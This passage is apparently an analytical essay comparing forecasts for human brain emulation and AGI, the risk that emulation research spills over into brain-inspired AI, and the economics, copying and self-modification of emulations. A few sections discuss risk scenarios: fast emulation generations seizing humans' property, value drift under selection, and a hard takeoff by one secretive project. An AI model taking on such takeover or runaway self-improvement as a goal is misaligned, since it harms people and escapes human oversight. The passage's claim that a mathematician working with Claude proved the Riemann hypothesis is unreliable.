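Neuroscientists as a group are much more pessimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They found 33 through a list of researchers who study how brains store memories, and the other 279 through the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. The survey asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, and asked the same about a mouse and a human.

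| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are the median answers. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075, which is later than Sandberg's median. Even the date for emulating the worm is more than a decade later than Schons's dates for the fly.

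Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Respondents had to imagine an emulation that copies the original's internal causes so closely that its behavior is indistinguishable from the original's, a stricter standard than a convincing generic brain. The median date for human emulation is also imprecise because the answer options jumped from 2095 to 2125. Only 12 percent of the memory researchers and 7 percent of the conference group responded, so the sample may not represent the field.

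Some of the pessimism is about whether a preserved brain holds the information an emulation would need. The median respondent saw a 40 percent chance that anyone could, even in theory, reproduce an animal's long-term memory from its preserved brain plus recordings from other members of its species. The median estimate rose to 62 percent with recordings from the same animal's brain cells. That is a problem for human emulation, because researchers can record from only a tiny part of a living human brain.

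Two other surveys from 2025 are easy to mistake for forecasts of emulation. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in fields such as AI, philosophy and forecasting when people would create a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median answers, which cover any kind of conscious computer, were a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to be capable of experience at all, but expected the first conscious systems to be based on machine learning. They gave a median chance of 27.5 percent that any digital mind would arrive before AGI, so the chance for an emulation must be lower.

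*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. On average, they estimated a 62 percent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. Fourteen of the 22 expected it to be available before any other method of revival. They weren't asked when emulation would become available, and people who choose to work in this field are likely to be optimists.

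The practitioners did give dates for an early requirement, preserving the wiring of an entire human brain well enough to trace it. Researchers have done this in laboratory animals by combining chemical fixation with cold storage. All who answered thought there was at least a 50% chance that someone would demonstrate this in several donated human brains by 2040. Even on this optimistic view, the first step in copying a person may be more than a decade away.

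There are almost no forecasts for living neural tissue. The surveys above are about software. Hartung's remark in 2023 that a system as smart as a mouse could be decades away is one scientist's guess, and it doesn't address human-level intelligence. Biology does set a minimum time, though, because the years of education would begin only after developers had worked out how to grow the tissue and keep it alive.

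### Forecasts for AI

AI forecasters disagree with each other too, but about much nearer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of human professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor.

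The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

Other methods give earlier dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now center on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they reviewed, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. They also warn that the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, and that too few forecasts have been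 resolved to show which methods work.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project expects faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast starts from $u$, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies, and assumes that $u-1$ grows exponentially:

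$$u(t)-1 = (u_0-1)\,2^{t/d}$$

One author estimates that today's speedup $u_0$ is 2, that the doubling time $d$ is 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in $5\log_2 19$, or about 21 months, in early 2028. Today's speedup is the weakest input, because its estimate relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overrate it. The author's lower limit is 1.04, and starting from that value, the same growth rate would still reach 20 in under four years.

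A more cautious author gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An automated coder would speed up the research that could lead to superintelligence.

Recent experience favors the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.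 Less than two years later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel made the same kind of mistake. Its experts expected that the best model at the end of 2026 would be able to complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

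Forecasters aren't always this far off. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Most of the other predictions were fairly close, although AI did much better than expected on a hacking test. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) found that, among the individual forecasters it tracked, nearly all who changed their forecasts in 2025 moved AGI later, while all who changed them in the first months of 2026 moved it sooner. These shifts are reason to doubt any single date, but they are small compared with the gap between AGI forecasts and most emulation forecasts.

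### How far the dates overlap

| Forecast | Milestone | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2053 (25%) | 2064 | 2080 (75%) |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s | None given | Late 2090s |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation | 2075 (10%) | 2125 | 2200 (90%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
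| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, cautious author | Automated coder | January 2030 (60%) | None given | January 2035 (80%) |

Sandberg's dates and the expert panel's overlap a good deal. Suppose that both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Sandberg's median is 14 years later, and the standard deviations are about 20 and 19 years. If both technologies arrive, the chance that emulation comes first is then

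$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-14}{\sqrt{20^2+19^2}}\right) \approx 0.3$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Three in ten is a much better chance than most discussions of AI allow for, but it is almost certainly too high.

The chance that emulation arrives first depends heavily on Sandberg's dates for emulation. With the neuroscientists' dates, it drops to roughly one in twenty. It also depends on the panel's late dates for AI, and the panel has already forecast too late a date once. If AGI arrives before 2040, the chance that emulation came first is only 2.4 percent in Sandberg's model.

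The two dates aren't independent either. Progress in AI brings emulation closer, since the tracing software that has cut the cost of connectomes is AI. So if emulation comes early, AI probably came early too. Both technologies also need chips and a stable economy, so a war or a long depression would delay both. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the dates, the 30 percent falls to about 24 percent, and with a correlation of 0.8 it falls to about 13 percent.

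An emulation that arrived after AGI could still come before superintelligence, because AGI as the panel defines it isn't yet superintelligent. But the gap may be short. In the AI Futures Project's update, the cautious author thinks it quite unlikely that more than five years would separate an automated coder from an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, once AI also helps improve hardware. Overall, a few percent is a more reasonable estimate than 30 percent for the chance that a human emulation arrives first.

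### What could reverse the order

More funding is the most obvious way to speed up emulation. A few hundred researchers work on it worldwide, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A project with a budget on that scale could buy thousands of microscopes and scan many parts of a brain at once. It would have more trouble speeding up the steps that must happen in order, because researchers need a working emulation of a fly or fish before they can trust one of a mouse, and a working mouse emulation before they destroy a human brain to scan it.

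On Sandberg's assumptions, if such a program began in 2027 and hardware was no obstacle, it would have very roughly a 12 percent chance of having both a scan and a working model by 2037, and a 40 percent chance by 2047. That would make emulation a serious competitor to AI on the expert panel's dates, but not on the AI Futures Project's. It is also hard to see who would pay for the program. Revenue from each AI model helps to fund the next, while an unfinished emulation earns almost nothing. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026.

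Discovering that an emulation needs less detail than expected could help more than money. If wiring and a few simple rules were enough, neuroscience would no longer be the slowest part. If that part were also solved, Sandberg's assumptions would give a program starting in 2027 about even odds of success by 2037. But the scan would still have to show every synapse, so the discovery would save little on microscopes. Ten years is also an optimistic estimate for a scan that could take 19,000 of today's machines a decade. Results from worms and flies so far give little reason to expect that wiring and a few simple rules would be enough for learning and memory.

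AI progress could also stall. The expert panel's answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, won't exist by 2065, which would give emulation researchers about four decades. A stall at about today's level would be best for emulation, because current AI can already help trace neurons and write simulation software. Nothing in the record of 2026 points to a stall, but the forecasts don't rule one out.

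Schons doubts that more AI would speed up emulation research as much as people expect. Emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them slow chemistry, and much of the skill comes only from years in a laboratory. If that is right, a stall in AI would hurt emulation less than other fields, and the extra time would outweigh the loss.

The last way emulation could arrive first is through a deliberate halt to AI development. In Caviola and Saad's survey, one reason given for expecting AGI first was that emulation could come first only with a coordinated moratorium on building AGI through machine learning. Even on Schons's optimistic schedule, a halt that began in 2027 would have to last about twenty years, and might have to last seventy. It would have to exempt the AI tools that emulation researchers use. It would also have to restrict how AGI is built, because a ban on all machines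 with human-level intelligence would ban emulations too.

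## Would work on emulation produce brain-inspired AI first?

Emulation research could produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation, because AI developers can use partial results long before anyone can emulate a person. But AI has borrowed little from emulation work so far, and a $100 million program would probably make AI arrive only days sooner. The risk of getting brain-inspired AI first would be greater if researchers worked out how the brain learns.

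### How partial results spill over

An emulation project needs hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Salamon points out that all three would also speed up work on AI modelled on the brain. A developer of brain-inspired AI doesn't need any of them in finished form.

| Partial result | Why it isn't an emulation | What an AI developer could take from it |
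|---|---|---|
| Fast computers for sparse, irregular networks | There is no brain data to run on them | Cheaper hardware for new kinds of network |
| A wiring map | It doesn't show how connections change | Circuit layouts to imitate |
| An accurate model of single neurons | It leaves out how a brain connects them | A more capable building block |
| The update rules | They contain nobody's memories | A new way for machines to learn |

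An old comparison between emulation and porting software helps explain the last row. *Singularity Rising*, excerpted in a page of extracts called *brain emulation*, compares a brain emulator to a program that runs Atari games on a modern computer. The program's user doesn't have to know why a game has blue dots, but whoever wrote the program had to know exactly how the Atari console worked. In a brain, the "console" includes the update rules, and the "game" is what one person has learned. People can emulate a brain without understanding the "game", but the "console" may be what AI developers most want to understand.

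Salamon considered which of the three inputs a funder could speed up. Hardware is hard to influence, and engineers can automate imaging. Computational neuroscience seemed the most likely bottleneck, and more research money would help, but it is also the input from which AI developers could borrow the most.

Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*. He thought AI would probably arrive first even if emulation advanced quickly, because developers could build brain-inspired AI from partial emulations. In an article for The Conversation the same year, he expected emulation work to lead to such AI very early, before anyone had produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind.

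A commenter in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* doubted that work on emulation would produce brain-inspired AI first. The commenter argued that a good model of a neuron gets you about as close to brain-inspired AI as a transistor gets you to ordinary AI, because someone still has to work out how to put the parts together. Another commenter replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them, and that some of its subsystems are simple enough to copy early. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that AI developers could borrow from the brain. So far, Shiu's fly model, which uses real wiring and very simple neurons, has given them only a demonstration of feeding and grooming.

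### Early opinion

People who thought emulation would be safer didn't necessarily want to speed it up. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. At a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit, participants considered whether to speed up the technology. Their best guess was no, mainly because they thought that pushing emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

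The two results are compatible, since emulation could be safer if it arrived but still not be worth pursuing if the attempt mostly advanced brain-inspired AI. Neither is strong evidence, because both groups met in connection with the same conference series and the workshop's report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it collected opinions.

In the online discussion, one reader asked whether the timing argument also counted against speeding up engineered AI, and a defender of the workshop's conclusion said it did. The reader suggested that funders might still support the parts of emulation research that contribute least to brain-inspired AI.

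### Why brain-inspired AI ranked last

The spillover matters partly because brain-inspired AI may be less safe than the alternatives. Eth reports that Bostrom considers it the least safe of the three routes. A system based loosely on the brain would be messier than one designed from the ground up, so developers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation would copy from the original brain. For example, developers might reproduce how the cortex learns without reproducing whatever makes people feel guilt or affection.

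Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, with similarity to the human brain on the horizontal axis and expected safety on the vertical. Expected safety falls at first as designs get messier, then rises steeply near a full copy, which would include human values. An emulation might be the messiest design of all, but on this view its makers wouldn't have to specify its values from scratch.

The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on measurements, and the success of language models has weakened that argument. Eth assumed that engineered AI would be relatively tidy, but training sets a language model's weights, and nobody writes out the resulting program in readable form. Language models have also learned more about human values from human writing than Eth assumed, though knowing about a value doesn't guarantee acting on it. Brain-inspired AI could still be more dangerous, but the case for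 ranking it clearly last is weaker than it was in 2017.

The ranking led Bostrom to suggest that promoting engineered AI might be better even if emulation would be safer, because pushing for emulation could accidentally produce brain-inspired AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists less worry about brain-inspired AI as one of the conditions that favor promoting emulation.

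Eth looked for a technology that would help emulation more than it would help the dangerous alternative, brain-inspired AI. He proposed nanoscale neural probes, which would record chemical and electrical activity from inside a living brain. He argued that emulation would probably need these probes because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, whereas designers of brain-inspired AI could fill gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms.

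The probes would also help brain-inspired AI catch up with engineered AI. Eth thought the net effect could still be good, because a small speedup is more likely to change which technology comes first when the two are close, and he expected emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive close together. This argument works only if engineered AI isn't far ahead. Suppose that without the probes, brain-inspired AI would typically come 5 years before emulation, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and that the probes bring brain-inspired AI forward by one year and emulation by two. Suppose also that the gap between brain-inspired AI and engineered AI is independent of the gap between brain-inspired AI and emulation, and has a standard deviation of 10 years.

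| Typical position of engineered AI | Chance that brain-inspired AI comes first, without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years behind brain-inspired AI | 82% | 77% |
| 20 years ahead of brain-inspired AI | 1.9% | 2.3% |

If engineered AI is well behind, the probes reduce the danger, as Eth hoped. If it is well ahead, which looks much more like the situation in 2026, they slightly increase the danger, though from a very low starting point.

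### The case that emulation research does harm

Some opponents of emulation research think it is harmful unless it succeeds completely, because most of the benefit comes only once an emulation is finished. An emulation needs many separate advances, some much harder than others, so they expect a typical program to achieve the easier ones and get stuck. AI companies, which are better equipped than neuroscientists to turn an idea into a working system, would then use whatever the program had published.

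They reject two obvious ways around this. A project would struggle to keep its results secret until it had a finished emulation, because the work would take many years and a large staff, some of whom would leave, and even the news that something is possible helps competitors. Trying to copy the brain without understanding it would not avoid the problem either, because in practice researchers would have to test models of small pieces, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a patch of cortex first.

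A third option is to use machine learning to fill in what the scan doesn't show. Training can find settings that make the model work, but they may differ from the brain's. The result might behave like a human for 30 seconds, then become less human as its artificial learning rules changed it. In that case, researchers would have made the system more capable but not much more human, and would have shown AI companies how to do the same.

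The last option is to leave out learning. This would avoid uncovering the most sensitive knowledge, but the emulation would stay coherent for perhaps a minute, and language models can already do much of what it could do.

There is some evidence that people would exploit neuroscience in this way. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, wants to collect brain data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". This shows demand for such results, but it also means that someone may find them whether or not emulation researchers do.

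How serious this risk is depends on the odds that emulation succeeds. Suppose a program has a 3 percent chance of producing an emulation in time to matter, and otherwise leaves only partial results. To break even, a success would have to do about 32 times as much good as the partial results do harm. That is a demanding standard if the partial results bring dangerous AI forward by years, but an easy one if they barely speed it up.

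### Wiring maps and learning rules

The risk also depends on the kind of emulation research. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, looks good from the standpoint of AI risk. One reason to agree is that people who map wiring aren't trying to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm.

Experience with small animals supports this. Modelers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, but it hasn't shown them how the worm learns. The virtual fly that learned to avoid an odor needed a learning rule that didn't come from its wiring map. Much of the borrowing has also been from AI to emulation research, since the software that traces neurons through microscope images is ordinary AI.

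Theorists could still use a wiring map to rule out proposed algorithms for the cortex that the real circuits couldn't carry out. With recordings from the same animal, they could rule out more. So wiring maps probably speed up the search for learning rules a little, but much less than experiments designed to find those rules.

A cautious funder could therefore pay for microscopes, preservation and tracing, but not for research on the update rules. But those rules are what emulation most lacks, so the safer research on its own would produce excellent maps without producing an emulation that could do a researcher's job.

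### How much sooner would AI arrive?

A rough estimate from 2026, made with help from Claude, is that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AI forward by about a day. It treats emulation research as a share of neuroscience, and neuroscience as a share of the causes of AI progress. Suppose AI is $T$ years away, neuroscience accounts for a fraction $F$ of the progress, and the world spends $S$ a year on the relevant neuroscience. An extra investment $I$ then brings AI forward by

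$$\Delta = F\,T \times \frac{I}{S\,T} = \frac{F\,I}{S}\ \text{years.}$$

The result doesn't depend on when AI arrives. If AI is further away, neuroscience has longer to contribute, but the investment is a smaller share of everything spent in the meantime, and these two effects cancel out.

| Assumption or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress, $F$ | 1% | 3% | 10% |
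| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, $I/S$ | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate of 3 percent comes partly from a list of 20 major ideas in deep learning. Neuroscience was a direct cause of only two, the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and convolutional networks, which recognize images, in 1989. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13, including backpropagation and the transformer design behind language models, have none. Some of the weak connections are doubtful. For example, Richard Sutton drew on psychology and mathematics for a key method of reinforcement learning he published in 1988, and the famous evidence that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way came almost a decade later.

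AI's progress over the past few years has come mostly from scale, and it's hard to find a recent advance in language models that depended on a discovery about neurons. Supporters of neuroscience-based AI argue that most of the field's major designs drew on the brain, and that industry scaled up ideas it hadn't invented.

The assumption about spending is weaker. The calculation treats a dollar of emulation research as no more useful to AI than the average dollar of relevant neuroscience, which the opponents dispute. If emulation research were ten times as useful, the central estimate of how much sooner AI would arrive would be about eight days. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion program would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks on the central assumptions and by a year on the high ones.

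An average can also reflect a small chance of a large effect. The high figure roughly matches a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and saves AI developers five years. In that case, emulation research would probably not speed up AI at all, but there is a small chance it might help to speed it up by years.

### What language models changed

When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, AI developers might well have been missing an essential idea, and the brain was an obvious place to look for it. Since then, they have built language models with hardly any new help from neuroscience. Brain-inspired AI would now have to overtake systems that improve every few months and have far more money behind them, so emulation research is less likely to decide which kind of AI comes first.

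The most plausible remaining spillover concerns learning. Language models do most of their learning before release, while animals learn throughout their lives, often from a few examples. Supporters of neuroscience-based AI argue that more scale won't close this gap. If they are right, the brain's update rules could be very valuable to an AI company. Today's companies could test a promising rule far faster than anyone could in 2014, because they have much more computing power and AI to help with the experiments. If they are wrong, developers will find their own solution, as they have with most problems so far.

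Timing also makes the spillover less likely. Each round of experiments measuring how human neurons change requires months of growing cells, and nobody knows how many measurements are needed to work out the rules governing those changes. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, it may well come before this work has produced anything AI developers can use.

The spillover argument is now a poor reason to oppose preserving, scanning or mapping brains while budgets stay near current levels. It is a better reason to be cautious about a multibillion-dollar effort to discover how the brain learns, whether its leaders want to emulate a brain or, like Flourish, to find the brain's algorithm.

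## How fast would things change once a human emulation ran?

The speed of change would depend mostly on which requirement for emulation was met last. If computing power came last, the first emulations would be scarce and expensive, and people would have expected them. If neuroscience came last, there might already be enough cheap hardware to run many copies at once. An emulation that worked today would cost about $40,000 an hour and think at most about five times as fast as a person, so it would hardly affect the economy until computing became much cheaper.

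### The ingredient that arrives last

Sandberg and Carl Shulman first made this argument about AI, as Sandberg explained in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level machine will use about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They can't run many more copies until factories make more chips. But if developers spend decades looking for the right software while chips keep improving, then by the time they find it they will have far more computing power than they need to run it, and can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang. Emulation could produce one too, if chips kept improving while neuroscientists worked out how to turn a scan into a working model.

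The Monte Carlo model behind the 2064 date gives a rough idea of the possible overhang. For each run, Sandberg calculated how many emulations a million dollars of computing could support when the last prerequisite arrived. Emulations would start to compete with human workers at roughly a million dollars each.

| Last to arrive | Share of cases | Emulations per million dollars | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
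| Computing power | 56% | 0.001 to 1 | Emulations of small animals come well before |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Often up to about 1,000, sometimes vastly more | Possibly very little |
| Scanning | 8% | Often up to about 1,000, sometimes vastly more | Not estimated, but a few brains may supply most of the copies |

The first row follows from the model's budgets, which range from $1 million to $1 billion. When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation costs a project's entire budget, so $1 million buys between a thousandth of an emulation and a whole one.

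The results vary enormously when neuroscience or scanning is the last technology to arrive. The top quarter of these cases start at several billion emulations per million dollars, and the top tenth at $10^{16}$, which is more than a million for every person alive. These extremes occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after chips have been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg didn't know how seriously to take them. How often each technology comes last is also uncertain, since with older computing data neuroscience came last in 51 percent of cases and hardware in 32 percent.

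The chips that AI companies already own make it even more likely that neuroscience will be the last requirement for emulation to be met. They don't yet amount to a large hardware overhang, though, because the chips are still far too expensive for emulations to replace workers.

### An economy of copies

Emulations could change an economy in ways that human workers can't. Salamon points out that people could copy an emulation across all available hardware, move it to faster chips, or save it at peak productivity and restore that version whenever its performance slipped.

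Hanson, an economist, built a detailed forecast on these abilities in *The Age of Em* (2016). In it, an employer trains one emulation for a job and then makes as many copies as the work requires, so the cost of training hardly matters. Many copies exist only for a short task. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does two hours of plumbing, and then all but one end. The remaining copy remembers a life of short working days, although the copies together spent nearly all their hours working. A manager sped up 21 times could also replace a company's top 21 managers and wouldn't need meetings with the other twenty.

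Copying also pushes wages down. As long as another worker would earn more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making one. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. Biological humans couldn't live on such wages. Those who owned property or shares could live on their investments in a booming economy, but people who owned nothing would need help.

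The forecast of rapid growth rests on an argument in *Brain emulation economies* (2015). Factories today can make machines quickly, but the supply of skilled workers grows slowly, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If factories could make workers too, labor and capital would grow together, and the economy might double in a month or less.

An earlier and more cautious calculation comes from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It adapts a standard growth model in which output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, human workers $H$, machine workers $U$, ordinary computers $M$ and all other capital $K$:

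$$Y = A\,(H+U)^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

While machine workers are too expensive, $U$ is zero and the slow growth of the human population limits the economy. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep adding them, and steady growth settles at

$$g = \frac{a + (\alpha+\gamma)\,p}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}$$

where $a$ is the growth rate of general technology and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.02$ and $a = 1$ percent a year, with computer prices halving every two years. The economy then grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Without machine workers, it grows by 4.3 percent and takes 16 years to double. Competitive wages fall as fast as computer prices, so they halve every two years.

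Nearly all of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If $p$ were zero, the formula would give growth of 4.3 percent, the same as before machine workers arrived. The model also assumes that doubling every input raises output only 1.7-fold, because some other resource, such as land, stays scarce. In his later forecasts, where the economy doubles within weeks, Hanson removes that limit for the early years because he assumes raw materials are still plentiful. The economy can then double about as fast as factories can produce their own weight in new equipment.

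The later forecasts also rely on economic history. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would mean doubling every three weeks to three months. But two jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, and no evidence that emulation would cause it. Alongside the growth model, Hanson cited a projection of this kind with a median date of about 2025 for an economy that doubles every year or two. That date has passed without any such change, though Hanson said the projection was very uncertain.

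### Objections to the forecast

Hanson's assumption about AI has held up worst. He expected other forms of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated workers. AI is already well past halfway in many kinds of work. If it can do a job for less than an emulation costs to run, employers will have no reason to copy a person, and the speed of growth will depend on AI.

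Other economists agree more about growth than about wages. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but that wages might rise or fall, depending on natural resources and other factors. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how they could fall if machines can do every kind of work while some essential input can't grow to match. Even in Hanson's model, human wages rise with the economy if customers still want some services from real humans and those services keep a one-twentieth share in production. The economy's doubling time then lengthens to 27 months.

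The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson relied too much on how people usually behave. Employers would choose whom to copy, and Caplan expects them to choose humble workaholics who would serve without complaint. Hanson also expects employers to be selective, but to choose smart, conscientious people who keep most of their normal habits. If Caplan is right, the economy might grow just as fast, but Hanson's account of its social life would be mostly wrong.

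Caplan's other objection, in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), is about how much could happen in one human year. Suppose each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything humans own. If emulations are so fast that a hundred generations pass in a year, the chance that one of them does so is

$$1-0.995^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

Hanson replied that he had offered reasonable hope for the year or two that the emulation era might last, and had never promised safety after that. He based that hope on how societies treat retired people, whose property others could take but generally don't, because everyone relies on the same property rights. Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation brings a separate risk, which is too pessimistic if stable institutions carry over from one generation to the next. But it shows that a society that seems calm to very fast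 minds could be extremely unstable for everyone else.

Copies might also cooperate too closely for Hanson's competitive market to last. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressure would favor groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

### Emulations that improve emulation

Emulated engineers could work on making emulations cheaper, which would allow more emulated engineers. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, describes the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge $s$ is all the research done so far, $h$ is the project's hardware, and $e$ is the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge grows:

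$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

With ten times the hardware, the project reaches every level of knowledge in a tenth of the time. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on $e$. If each doubling of knowledge doubles efficiency $r$ times, progress accelerates only when $r$ is greater than 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the same condition for AI and argues that $r$ might be low because improvements get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Nobody has measured $r$ for emulation.

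Shulman thought a government could give a project enough hardware to run millions of copies at once, and that the project might then leave every rival behind. Hanson disagreed in a debate that same year. He expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily, but thought the rest would take hard work on many small improvements, which would leak to competitors. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept emulated workers. Rivals could also invest in research, and a company that used its emulations for research would give up the income from renting them out. Shulman answered that a project that alone knew how to make cheap emulations would get much more research for each dollar than its rivals. His case therefore depends heavily on secrecy. It also depends heavily on price, since the feedback starts only when an emulated engineer costs less than a human one.

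Emulations could also try to improve their own minds. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, tangled software that is very hard to edit sensibly. But evolution improved brains without anyone understanding them, and a project could do something similar much faster by making many copies of one emulation, changing each slightly or giving each a different education, testing them all, and keeping the best. It could then copy the winner onto all its hardware and repeat the process.

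Most changes to a working brain would do harm, but selecting the best of many altered copies can still raise ability. If the average change lowers ability by one point, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 copies would typically be about 1.5 points better than the original, and ten rounds would add about 15 points. Most of the other 99 copies in each round would be worse off, and some might be badly damaged people.

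A person's values could change along the way because the tests measure only ability. In the same example, suppose that each change also shifts some value, such as concern for strangers, by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. Selection wouldn't favor shifts in either direction or correct them, so after ten rounds the value would typically have moved about $\sqrt{10}$, or three points. A person has many values, and each would drift. A value would drift faster if it affected the scores. For example, a copy that didn't care about its friends might have more time to study.

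Saved copies offer some protection against unwanted changes in an emulation's values. In one of Shulman's scenarios, a project regularly returns its emulations to earlier states, and older versions check how learning and modification have affected the values of newer ones. This works well for routine jobs. It is harder with self-modification, because restoring an old copy to recover its values also discards the new abilities. Long gaps between rounds of modification would help, since the smarter copies could use the time to study how to limit changes in values, but a project in a race would be tempted to skip these gaps. The first scans will probably destroy the brain, so people who volunteer for them, and then for experiments on their own copies, are also likely to be unusually comfortable with risk.

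### What an emulation would cost today

One emulation at a plausible level of detail would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Each rents for around $2 an hour, so the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, and a million dollars would run it for about 25 hours. The full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

An hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed. A human expert might charge $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy uses 8 to 16 chips.

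Copies would also be scarce. By one projection, the world will have roughly 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. One percent of that capacity could run 20 emulations, and all of it could run only 2,000, far fewer than the millions of copies in Shulman's scenario.

Self-modification would be slow and expensive at these prices. Running 100 altered copies for one subjective year each, at five times human speed, would take 2 million chips for 73 days and cost about $7 billion. Ten rounds would take two years. Shorter tests would be cheaper but would miss slow changes in character.

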